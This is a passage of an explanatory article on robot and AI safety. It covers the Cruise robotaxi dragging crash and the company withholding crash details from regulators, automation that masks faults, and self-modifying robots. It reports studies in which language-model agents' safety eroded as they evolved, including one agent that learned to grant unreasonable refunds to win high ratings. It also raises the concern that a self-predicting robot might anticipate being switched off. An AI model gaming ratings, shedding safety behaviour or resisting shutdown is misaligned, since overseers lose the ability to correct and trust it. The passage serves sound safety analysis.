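Exponent, an engineering consultancy, traced the wrong choice mainly to the software recording an impact on the side of the car when the front had hit the woman, according to an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. She was low on the ground, and little but her legs was in view of the car's laser scanner (Carrier Management, 2024), so the tracking software put her in the wrong place. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered the pull-over.

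The car also had its own position wrong. It was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere further to pull over, but its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped and searched for another.

The car moved because of an error about where the woman was in relation to its body. It had also stopped recognising her as a person, but Exponent found that this made no difference, since the software responded to a collision with a pedestrian in the same way as to one with any other object that wasn't a vehicle.

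One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and 3.8 seconds after the impact a front wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, one rear wheel's rotation had drifted far enough from the other wheels' to trigger a fault mode, and the car came to rest three seconds after that. Without the fault mode, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). A crude comparison of wheel speeds stopped the car after the elaborate diagnosis had failed, because it only had to detect that the wheels weren't turning as they should, without identifying the cause.

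Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the car. He points out that, by Exponent's calculation, braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided hitting her, and that the car sped up slightly instead. Braking that soon is a demanding standard, because she had only just landed in the lane. But the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier, in full view of the car's camera, and software that treated that collision as a warning could have slowed the car before she landed.

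Koopman's criticism of the second movement is harder to answer. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for their help, even if it blocks traffic, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards a design that didn't wait. The industry calls the goal of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", but he notes that the term requires only a stable stop, which may not carry the lowest possible risk.

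Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay put in the same situation. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then, its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, five million miles of driving would have about a 5% to 39% chance of producing at least one such crash, so further ordinary road testing would have been an unreliable way to find the fault.

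California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The main reasons given in California DMV (2023) were that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved and that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Officials said the video they saw had ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators. It concluded that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video, in some cases over a bad connection, without mentioning the dragging aloud. It found no proof of intent to mislead and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

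Most of the financial penalties that followed were for what Cruise had left out of its reports of the crash. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It paid the state's utilities regulator a further $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Fortune, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). The crash was probably not the only reason, since KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* describes a unit already losing a lot of money.

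### Compensation that hides a decline

A fault can also stay hidden because the robot compensates for it successfully. Suppose a motor starts with 1.5 times the strength its job requires and loses 4% of its original strength each month. After m months, its strength as a multiple of what the job needs is

S(m) = 1.5 × (1 − 0.04m) = 1.5 − 0.06m

This reaches 1 after 8.3 months. Until then, the controller drives the motor harder each month and the arm lifts every load on time.

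| Month | Strength, as a multiple of need | Share of that strength in use | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 67% | Normal |
| 4 | 1.26 | 79% | Normal |
| 8 | 1.02 | 98% | Normal |
| 9 | 0.96 | 100% | Falls short |

Someone who checks only the robot's work sees eight good months and then a sudden failure, although the motor has been declining steadily all along.

Problems can start much earlier than the eighth month, because routine work is rarely the hardest thing a robot has to do. If an emergency stop with a full load needs 30% more strength than a normal lift, the motor is too weak for it after 3.3 months. For the next five months, the arm would do its daily work normally but could not stop as quickly as its designers promised.

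A more adaptable robot can mask the decline in more ways. It can shift work to other joints, take a different path or change its gait. This is useful as long as somebody knows it's happening, but the robot may have used up most of its spare capacity by the time its work suffers.

A robot can also compensate in a place where an engineer wouldn't think to look. Scientific American describes a robot that Lipson and Juan Zagal built with two controllers. One learned to chase blue dots of light and avoid red ones, while the other modelled how the first behaved. When the researchers switched the rewarded colour from blue to red, the second controller altered the incoming sensor data so that red looked blue and blue looked red. The robot adapted within four to ten physical trials. An engineer who inspected only the first controller would have found it unchanged, still chasing whatever appeared blue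 in its input.

### Two aircraft

Aviation has much more experience than robotics with machines that compensate for faults while people supervise. In February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power in its outermost right engine at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder in that mode and the crew didn't apply it. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left.

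The captain was concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed. Eventually the autopilot reached the limit of its correction and the aircraft began to roll. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, he also removed the correction it was still applying. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

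The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine, his failure to monitor his instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot. It also found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The case closely resembles the motor example. The flight looked level while the effort needed to keep it level grew, and it failed when that effort reached its limit. In this case, though, the pilots could have seen the warning, because the control wheel turned in front of them.

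The X-15 crash of November 1967 is a less exact match. The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where there is almost no air for its control surfaces to push against. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, meant to make it handle much the same at any altitude. The controller continually adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it reacted to a given error. It raised the gain until the aircraft began to oscillate very slightly, then held it near that level.

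On the fatal flight, electrical interference from an onboard experiment degraded the control system during the climb. Near the top, at about 266,000 feet, the aircraft drifted off its heading. The pilot, Michael Adams, seems to have misread an indicator and steered further in the wrong direction. Ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading. The aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound and came out of it in a steep dive.

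At that point the adaptive controller also failed. It began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser, so its corrections were far too strong. The nose pitched up and down more and more violently until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

The investigators attributed the initial loss of control to distraction, the misread display and possible vertigo, and the break-up to the controller. The crash is therefore evidence that an adaptive mechanism can itself fail, and may do so in the extreme conditions designers added it to handle. The MH-96 didn't hide a slow decline the way the 747's autopilot did.

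### Why supervisors are not ready

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, including taking over when the system fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they can't watch a display closely for long if almost nothing happens on it. To take over well, they also need to know what the system has been doing, which they mostly learn by controlling it themselves.

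She also noticed the masking problem. An automatic controller counteracts the changes that a fault causes, so the trend may only become visible when it's too late to correct. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A technician who takes over the weakening arm in the ninth month has seen eight months of normal work, may never have moved the arm by hand, and has to work with a motor that has no spare strength.

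Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, used China Airlines 006 to make a different argument in 1990. He thought the problem was that the automation could take control but couldn't keep people informed about how it was going, rather than that the aircraft had too much automation. He argued that a human co-pilot holding the wheel would have remarked that the aircraft kept pulling to the right and needed more and more correction. The autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew to this.

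Bainbridge's explanation supports having supervisors regularly operate the robot by hand, while Norman's supports changing the feedback the robot provides. The turned control wheel is evidence that making information available is not enough. Norman's imaginary co-pilot would also have interrupted the captain while he was thinking about something else.

### Can a robot report what it compensates for?

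A robot could both compensate for a fault and call for assistance, though Columbia Engineering presented these as alternatives. This would work well for the weakening motor, because the controller already sets how hard the motor works, so software could raise a warning when the motor uses 80% of its strength. That would happen just after the fourth month, leaving another four months to replace the motor.

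Lipson's group tested something similar on a model bridge, with sensors that tracked its vibrations. In simulation, the bridge's self-model identified weakened joints much sooner than conventional engineering methods. Lipson told Scientific American that this was enough "to turn on a red light if something's wrong". A bridge can't compensate for its weak joints, so its self-model is useful only for reporting them.

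A robot can only report a fault that changes something it measures, and it needs a prediction to compare the measurement with. This limits visual self-models, which don't predict forces. In the eighth month, the weak motor still moves the arm to every pose correctly, so the camera's view matches the prediction and the self-model doesn't reveal the fault.

| Fault | What a visual self-model would register | What would reveal the fault |
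|---|---|---|
| Weak motor that still reaches every pose | Nothing | Effort compared with the same lift when new |
| Bent link | Predicted and real outlines differ | The camera |
| Shoulder sensor 5° out | Predicted and real outlines differ | The camera or a second sensor |
| Worn brake that is rarely used | Nothing | A scheduled brake test |
| Slow drift, with the model relearned every night | A tiny change each night | Comparison with the original model |

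A hazard peculiar to robots that keep learning is that they can miss gradual changes in their own bodies. Suppose a robot updates its self-model every night and reports damage if its hand has moved by more than 5 millimetres since the previous version. A drift of 0.2 millimetres a night never triggers a report, but after a year it adds up to 73 millimetres. Each update makes the model accurate again but also removes the evidence that the body has changed. The simple fix is to keep the original model and compare each update against that as well.

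A robot that detects a fault still needs a rule for when to call somebody. Whether it can still do the job is a poor guide, as the motor shows. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a needless interruption, C, with the expected harm of carrying on. If p is the probability of a serious fault and H the harm it would do, the robot should call when

p × H > C

If an interruption costs $200 and a missed fault would cost $20,000, the robot should call for help as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. If a person is within reach, the potential harm, H, is much higher, so the threshold is even lower. The robot's behavior while it waits matters just as much. The Cruise car was connected to human operators within seconds, but it was already moving.

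With a low threshold, most calls will be false alarms. A robot that checks itself once a minute during an eight-hour shift, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, will produce about five false alarms per shift. If a real fault occurs once in 100 shifts, staff will deal with roughly 480 false alarms for every real one, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. For there to be only one false alarm per real fault, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 48,000 checks.

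The robot could wait until several checks in a row agree before concluding that it is damaged. This filters out brief glitches, but not false alarms with a lasting cause. For example, if a robot that finds its outline by colour moves in front of a leafy background, every check may wrongly indicate damage until it moves away.

Too many alarms can hide a real emergency. After a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast. The alarms came about every two seconds, too fast for anyone to assess each one.

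Reports also have to reach someone with the authority to act on them. Cruise's remote staff saw and heard the collision almost immediately, according to the notes of a later interview. But the company's incident team rated it as minor and took two hours to raise the rating. No one messaged the wider response group that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning.

Designers can avoid alarms for slow faults by always showing people how much reserve remains. A display that reads "88% of strength in use, 67% when new" is close to what Norman's co-pilot would have said, and a technician can check it during routine maintenance. Designers can also limit how far a robot can compensate. If the arm's controller never used more than 80% of the motor's strength, the arm would start to slow down or reject heavy loads after about four months, while it still had some strength left for an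 emergency stop.

That would be failing obviously, in Bainbridge's sense, but it gives up half of the eight months of work that compensation would have provided. It's probably a good trade for an arm that works next to people and has a technician nearby. The case is different for a rover on Mars, where nobody is close enough to be hurt and nobody can come to replace the motor.

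## Can a robot that keeps changing itself stay safe after it has been approved?

A safety test covers a robot as it was when tested. If the robot keeps learning, it may later act on a different policy, recognise objects differently, or plan with a self-model that nobody has tested. Self-modification is a lasting change that a robot makes to its own policy, memory or self-model after deployment. It can make an approval out of date even if no person has altered the robot.

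Small risks add up quickly when updates are frequent. Suppose a robot updates itself every night, and each update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a safety behaviour without anyone noticing. Over a year, the chance of at least one such break is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

With four updates a year it would be 0.4%, and engineers would have three months to test each one.

### Which robots change after delivery

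Most robots don't modify themselves yet. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026) reports that most humanoids learn before delivery, in simulation or from human demonstrations, and then run on a frozen policy. Any later change usually comes from the manufacturer. In a typical case from November, Noetix Robotics released an over-the-air update to its Bumi humanoid's voice interaction, dancing, daily operation and coordination with other robots (Gasgoo, *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot*, 2026). A company can test an update like this before releasing it.

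*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a research fleet of up to 96 robots that pool their experience and share one policy. When a robot fails, software searches other robots' successful attempts for moments that resemble roughly the last three seconds before the failure. It then trains the policy more heavily on the actions that worked, and the new policy goes back to the fleet. Success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a method that updates a general-purpose policy from a fleet's experience through reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through feedback on its results.

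People still label each attempt in the 96-robot fleet as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards. But the labels record only whether the robot finished the task. If an arm packages a phone correctly while swinging close to somebody's head, the attempt counts as a success, and the arm's movements become examples to copy.

Some of the publicity about "self-evolving" robots is about automating their development. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* reported in October 2026 that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree was developing a system to let its humanoids improve without human engineers. According to 陈 (2026), in *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, wants to use a large AI model to link searching for papers, writing code, training in simulation, testing on real robots and evaluating the results. That would automate much of an engineer's job, but it doesn't mean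 that a robot already working in a warehouse will rewrite its own policy.

Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes a laboratory system that comes closer. Its AI agents write control code for a real robot, revise it after seeing what happened, and keep the results as memories and reusable skills. The system averaged 91.1% success on eight manipulation tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's experience, lasts, and involves some initiative by the robot. The Bumi update doesn't count because the company wrote it, and the 96-robot fleet is a borderline case. So for commercial robots the problem is still mostly in the future, though laboratories have already built many of the parts needed for self-evolution.

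### Five parts and two loops

Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot as a state with five parts:

s = (π, Φ, M, W, B)

Here π is the policy and Φ is perception. M is memory, including stored skills and any learned simulator, and W is the workflow that breaks a job into steps. B is the body as the software represents it, including calibration and the self-model. The parts depend on one another. For example, a new sensor changes what the robot can perceive and may also require a new policy.

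The robot runs two loops at different speeds. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, it senses and acts while all five parts stay fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, it uses its accumulated experience e to propose a new state:

s_new = E(s_old, e)

This separation is useful for safety because it creates a moment when something can inspect a change before the robot acts on it. The survey then sets a goal for the robot's whole working life, which in simplified form is to maximise

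Σ (usefulness − ρ₁D − ρ₂R), with every state s inside a safe set

D is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify, R is the penalty for losing old abilities, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how much each matters. A large enough gain in usefulness can outweigh either penalty, but it cannot justify leaving the safe set. Where designers put a safety behaviour therefore matters a lot, because if losing it counts only towards R, the robot may give it up to work faster.

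### One new gripper and five layers of checks

Nguyen and colleagues arrange existing safety methods in five layers to keep a robot inside the safe set, starting with the layer that needs the fewest resources. They illustrate the first layer with a humanoid that has a replacement gripper, and the same example works for the others. Suppose the new gripper is 20 millimetres longer than the old one, and the robot proposes an update to how it grasps.

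**A bounded step.** The robot's learned simulator was trained only on data from the old gripper, so its predictions about grasping with the new one are uncertain. The first layer allows only a small correction, perhaps 5 millimetres, because a small mistake is easier to notice and undo than a large one. The robot checks the result over a few attempts, and the layer allows larger corrections as the uncertainty falls. But small steps can add up, as they do when a robot relearns its body every night, so the limit should also cover the total difference from the last version people approved.

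The robot then tries the update in simulation, using either a physics simulator or a simulator it has learned. If the simulated arm hits the table, the robot does not apply the update.

The next check requires the new version to perform at least as well as the old one on **protected safety skills**, which are behaviours that people have marked as essential, such as opening the hand when it has trapped somebody's fingers. The survey calls this requirement monotonicity.

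An update can pass the first three layers and still be unwanted. For example, it might improve grasping by making the robot squeeze twice as hard, which is fine for metal parts but could bruise peaches. The fourth layer compares the change with **what the operator intends**. This matters most when the robot has written its own goals or practice tasks, since no person may have reviewed them.

**Human control** applies throughout the update process. People can pause all updates, block changes to parts of the software, and restore an earlier version. It is the only layer of the five that still works after the robot has installed a bad update.

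Restoring an earlier version of the software, or rollback, may not make the robot in this example safe. Last month's version contains a self-model of the old gripper, so it was safe on a body the robot no longer has. Each saved version needs a record of the hardware it was approved for, and if no version matches the present hardware, the robot should probably stop using the gripper. Rollback is also harder in a fleet that pools its experience. Operators would have to restore every robot and remove the misleading experience from the shared pool, or the robots might learn the same thing again in the next update.

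Keeping changes outside the main neural network helps a robot stay safe after approval. Nguyen and colleagues find that recent systems increasingly put what they learn into small add-on modules, stored memories or readable code, which are easier to inspect and reverse than changes to the network's weights.

### What happened when software agents changed themselves

The best evidence that self-modification can erode safety comes from software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied large language model agents that improve through their own experience. They call it "misevolution" when this process leads to harmful outcomes without an attacker or deliberately harmful training.

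Researchers tested four kinds of change. Some models trained themselves on tasks they had generated. A coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies for later use. Other agents made tools in one task and reused them in another, where the tool could create a security hole. Finally, software spent 20 rounds optimising the sequence of steps an agent used to write code.

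| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through self-training | Safe responses to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Unsafe behaviour when reusing a tool, average of eight models | No baseline | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

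The memory result is the most striking because the model itself did not change; the agent had only gained notes on solving coding problems. It was compared with an agent that had no notes, so part of the drop in refusals could come from filling the prompt with coding advice of any kind. Either way, anyone who has to approve such an agent faces much the same problem. Instructing the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

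The optimised workflow also looked harmless. It produced three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one as the best, but a more detailed answer to a harmful request does more damage. This agent was fairly unsafe to begin with, so it is weaker evidence that a safe system can become unsafe.

Safety declined at different speeds. Shao and colleagues measured two self-training models every ten steps over 200 steps and found that safety fell gradually. In a simulated customer-service job, the safety of an agent that learned from memory was stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent gave a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

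The survey's first layer, a limit on the size of each update, might well have allowed the change in the refund case, because it amounted to one new memory. The important thing to limit is how much the robot's behaviour changes, which can be hard to tell from how much of its software has changed.

None of these agents had a body, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Refusing to write malicious code is also different from keeping a robot arm away from a person. But robots that plan with language models and store their experience have the same kinds of parts, and the 96-robot fleet also learns by copying whatever got a good result. It seems reasonable to expect similar failures in robots, although the percentages probably won't be the same.

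### A check that shares the robot's mistake

Nguyen and colleagues point out that these four routes leave out the body. Changes to a software agent's model, memory, tools and workflow all have counterparts in a robot, but a robot also has a body that wears down with use, which software does not. They argue that drift in the body model is a fifth route to misevolution and can undermine the protection against the other four.

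The trouble is circular. A robot tests a proposed update in a simulation, and the simulation contains the robot's model of its own body. If that model is wrong, the test is wrong in the same way. Suppose the robot with the new gripper still has the old length in its self-model, and an update makes it stop with its fingertips 15 millimetres from a glass screen. The real gap is

15 mm − 20 mm = −5 mm

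so the gripper hits the glass. The simulation shows a comfortable 15 millimetres. Running it 10,000 times gives the same answer 10,000 times, which may look like strong evidence.

Training in the simulator can make this worse. It keeps the changes that score best there, and some may score well because of an error in the simulated body.

The survey recommends taking smaller steps when the robot's model is uncertain. This works for the gripper if the uncertainty estimate rises after the replacement, but a model can also be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is also harder on real machines than in simulation. RAPT, a monitor described in the survey, beat the best alternative by 37% in simulation and by 12.5% on hardware.

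An outside measurement can test the self-model without relying on it. A robot could begin each shift by touching a metal post whose position somebody has surveyed. If the hand touches the post 20 millimetres earlier than expected, the self-model is wrong, whatever the simulation predicts. A fixed camera can check more poses in the same way.

These checks have practical limits. Somebody has to install the post and notice if a forklift moves it. A few touches test only a few poses, and a robot whose wrist gets bent out of shape an hour into the shift will work with an inaccurate self-model until the next check. Touching the post also won't detect a weak motor if the arm can still reach it.

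### Keeping versions of the body

*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic approach called KnowBody. A vision-language model, in this case GPT-6, controls a robot arm and consults a separate, partial model of the arm's body. The vision-language model's weights never change. The system stores what it learns in numbered versions of the body model and in rules about the effects of the robot's actions.

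KnowBody lets a robot update temporary knowledge immediately but delays lasting corrections. If the robot shifts its grip on a pen, it can immediately update its estimate of where the tip is. If its estimate of its finger length becomes doubtful, the system can stop using that estimate at once, but it installs a replacement only after the current run of work has ended and the new estimate has passed a test on fresh data. The pass criteria are fixed in advance, and failed attempts count, so the software can't keep trying until it gets a good result.

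When a robot corrects its model of its body, it also has to reinterpret its past experience. Suppose the robot once stopped with its finger apparently 8 millimetres from a cup, and the cup didn't move. If the finger turns out to be 5 millimetres longer than the model had it, the real gap was 3 millimetres, and any rule based on the 8-millimetre figure is wrong. KnowBody withholds every rule that depended on the old estimate, recalculates it from the original recordings, and tests it again before reuse.

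Learning cannot alter the limits on the arm's motion. Before each movement, a separate program checks joint limits, workspace and collisions between parts of the arm, and it can reject a plan that the body model supports. (It makes those checks with a model of the arm too, though one that uses fresh joint readings.)

In the main experiment, the robot had to place a toy duck in a box, push an apple, write a digit and pour water. It succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts with KnowBody and 4 of 16 when the same AI model worked without it. If the two set-ups were equally good, a gap that large would come up only about one time in 80. But Lou and colleagues switched off lasting updates for this comparison, so it shows the value of having a body model but provides little evidence about whether the robot can revise one safely.

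With updates switched on, the model needed 29% to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success on each task than for its first, which is evidence that it worked more efficiently. The experiments did not include a swapped gripper or a deliberately false estimate, which would have shown whether the tests catch a bad update.

KnowBody's checks are also only partly independent of the system they check. A separate reviewer decides whether a task has succeeded, without seeing the planner's reasoning. But Lou and colleagues acknowledge that both may run on the same AI model and use the same cameras. Lasting updates depend on measurements instead of the reviewer's opinion, which is better, but most of those measurements also come from the cameras. If somebody knocks a camera out of place and nothing detects it, the proposed update and its test could share the same error.

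### Forgetting a skill that the robot rarely uses

A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so training on a new task can damage an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Safety behaviours are especially vulnerable because robots seldom use them. A robot may lift 10,000 boxes between emergencies, so training on its recent experience would do almost nothing to preserve its emergency behaviour.

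The average score can even improve while this happens. Suppose a test has 995 ordinary tasks and five emergencies. The old version completes 90% of the ordinary tasks and handles every emergency, scoring 90.05% overall. The new version completes 95% of the ordinary tasks and fails every emergency, but it scores 94.5%, so it would look better to anyone who compared only the totals.

Shao and colleagues saw something like this in an agent that operates a computer. The agent at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after training itself on tasks chosen to address its failures, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

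Roboticists have ways to reduce forgetting. One system in the survey, LEGION, learned ten manipulation tasks in sequence with an average forgetting score of zero and a success rate of 84%. Another, SkillsCrafter, learned 18 skills with 16.0% forgetting, compared with 20.8% for the best alternative of its type. These figures are for skills like moving objects, where an average of 16% might be tolerable, but such an average would not guarantee that an emergency stop still works.

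Keeping the old network frozen and adding modules to it, as the Munich robot does, protects the stored skill better but doesn't guarantee that the robot will use it. If a new module takes over in a situation where the old network would have stopped the robot, the stopping behaviour is still stored but has no effect.

The survey's monotonicity layer addresses this directly. If a_k is the robot's score on safety skill k, an update is acceptable only if

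a_k(new) ≥ a_k(old) for every protected skill k

Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule. They also found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can keep improving while both its surroundings and its body change.

One reason may be the amount of testing required. To be 95% confident that a behaviour fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that takes 50 hours, which doesn't fit between nightly updates. Most of the testing would have to move into simulation, where an error in the self-model can make the results wrong. A practical compromise would be to update less often and run a smaller set of physical tests each time on the behaviours that matter most.

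A robot also has to forget some things, such as the calibration of a gripper it no longer has. So the protected list should probably specify results, like a maximum stopping distance, and leave the robot free to change how it achieves them. If the new gripper is heavier, the arm has to start braking earlier to stop in the same space, and a robot that kept its old braking behaviour would fail the test.

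## Does predicting its own future make a robot safer or harder to control?

Engineers usually make a robot safe by listing everything that could go wrong and designing a response to each item. The list is fairly short for a fenced factory cell, but nobody can complete it for a hospital corridor, because nobody can foresee everything that patients, visitors and trolleys might do. Winfield argued in 2014 that a robot in such a place should find hazards itself, as they arise, by simulating the result of each of its possible next actions. The simulation has to include the robot, so he concluded that safe autonomous robots may be impossible without some functional self-awareness.

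The opposing worry is that a robot able to predict the results of its own actions might also predict the result of being switched off.

### How the consequence engine works

Winfield's consequence engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. A tracking system measures the positions of the robot and nearby objects, and the speed of any that are moving. These measurements go into a simulator that contains models of the surroundings and the robot's body, and a copy of the robot's controller. The simulator runs one possible action for a fixed time, records where everything ended up and whether anything collided, then resets and runs the next. After the last run, an evaluator applies a safety rule, such as "no collisions", and sends the controller a list of the safe actions. The controller picks the one that best suits its task.

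In Winfield's example, a robot has a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead.

| Action | Simulated movement | Predicted result | On the safe list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Hits the wall | No |
| Straight ahead | 10 cm | Falls into the hole | No |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision | Yes |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision | Yes |

The controller chooses "ahead right", which takes the robot closer to its destination. Engineers didn't have to write a rule about holes, because the simulated robot collides with the bottom of this one.

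When every action is dangerous, Winfield suggests scoring the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and choosing the least bad option. He then scores the danger to people in the same way. If a woman is about to walk into the hole, three of the robot's four actions leave her with a 10. The fourth puts the robot in her way, and the low-speed collision scores 4 for each of them. With a rule that ranks her safety above its own, the robot bumps into her. Winfield notes that this resembles two of Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm and require it to protect itself.

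He also claims that adding the engine cannot make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is only more cautious. If it wrongly approves an unsafe one, the controller could have chosen that action without the engine.

The claim doesn't hold if both errors happen together. Suppose the controller would have kept the robot still, but the engine rejects this because it wrongly predicts that a trolley will hit the robot. The engine then approves driving forward because it has missed the hole, and the robot falls in when it would otherwise have stayed out. Something similar happened in the Cruise collision, when the car's software rejected the place where the car had already stopped. The claim also doesn't cover the rule about protecting people. If the woman has seen the hole and is about to step round it, the robot collides with her unnecessarily.

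### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine on small wheeled robots. One robot had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide while five others drove around in it at random. The researchers counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 centimetres. The danger ratio was the share of the journey it spent in danger.

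In a comparison run without the engine, the same robot drove straight for the far end of the corridor and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. With the engine, it simulated about nine possible moves every half-second, looking between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead. The predictions included the other robots bouncing off the walls and avoiding one another.

| Average result | Reactive robot | Robot with the engine |
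|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio, real robots | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Danger ratio, simulated robots | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Time taken, real robots | 19.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds |
| Distance covered, real robots | 1.93 metres | 2.65 metres |

The averages come from 54 runs with real robots and 88 in simulation. Winfield later rounded the improvement to a drop from about 20% to zero, in Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018). This is roughly true of the simulated robots, but the real robot still spent 2% of its time too close to another robot. It also took 61% longer than the reactive robot and travelled 37% further.

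Part of the improvement probably came from better sensing. The reactive robot could not detect anything 22 centimetres away, so it could not keep that much space clear. The robot with the engine received every robot's position from an external motion-capture system. A fairer comparison would have used a reactive robot that had the same position data and was programmed to steer away from anything that came near. The danger ratio also measures intrusions into personal space rather than injuries, and the reactive robot generally avoided collisions by swerving.

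People would be much harder to predict than the five robots, which Blum and colleagues describe as stand-ins for pedestrians absorbed in their phones. The engine had an exact copy of the software that drove those robots, and nobody has such a copy for a pedestrian. The researchers also wrote the models of the robots and the corridor by hand. Only one robot had an engine. If two robots with engines met, they might dodge from side to side like people on a pavement, although small random differences in their movements would probably break the deadlock.

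### Speed, timing and proof

Winfield anticipated several of these difficulties in 2014, including that a simulation detailed enough to trust may be too slow to use. He cites ECCE-Robot, a complex humanoid whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that rate, simulating ten seconds ahead takes 40 seconds for one action and nearly three minutes for four. The corridor simulation ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop, but it only had to model simple machines on a flat floor. Faster computers help, but a humanoid among people also has far more possible actions to simulate.

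It's also hard to choose how far ahead a robot should simulate. If it simulates only half a second, it may not detect the hole in time, but if it simulates too far, it will eventually find danger at the end of every action and never move. The corridor robot extended the look-ahead for an action by half whenever the action was safe in simulation, and cut the look-ahead by a fifth whenever it wasn't. Winfield suggests running the engine only when something nearby starts to move, and slowing the robot down in the meantime.

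Proving that the engine works may be the hardest part, because it is meant to handle situations nobody anticipated, and nobody can write tests for those. Winfield's partial answer is that the engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict and engineers can check its logic mathematically. Such a proof would cover only the step from inputs to verdict, so the verdict could still be wrong if the tracker got the woman's position wrong.

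Winfield thought adding learning would not compromise the robot's safety and might improve it. That now looks optimistic, because an error in a relearned self-model carries over into the robot's own tests. Even an accurate update may change the engine's result for a situation engineers have already checked.

### Changing whose outcome counts

Even a perfect prediction doesn't determine what the robot uses it for. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a robot called Walter, which has X-ray vision, helping a woman play a shell game against a swindler. They built a version with two Nao humanoid robots, one playing the woman and the other playing Walter. The floor had two buttons, and only Walter had information about which was correct.

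About once a second, Walter extrapolated the woman's path and simulated five options: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either one. The simulation assumed that she would go wherever he pointed. Each outcome then received a score for the woman and another for Walter, based on how far from the wrong button each of them would end up:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

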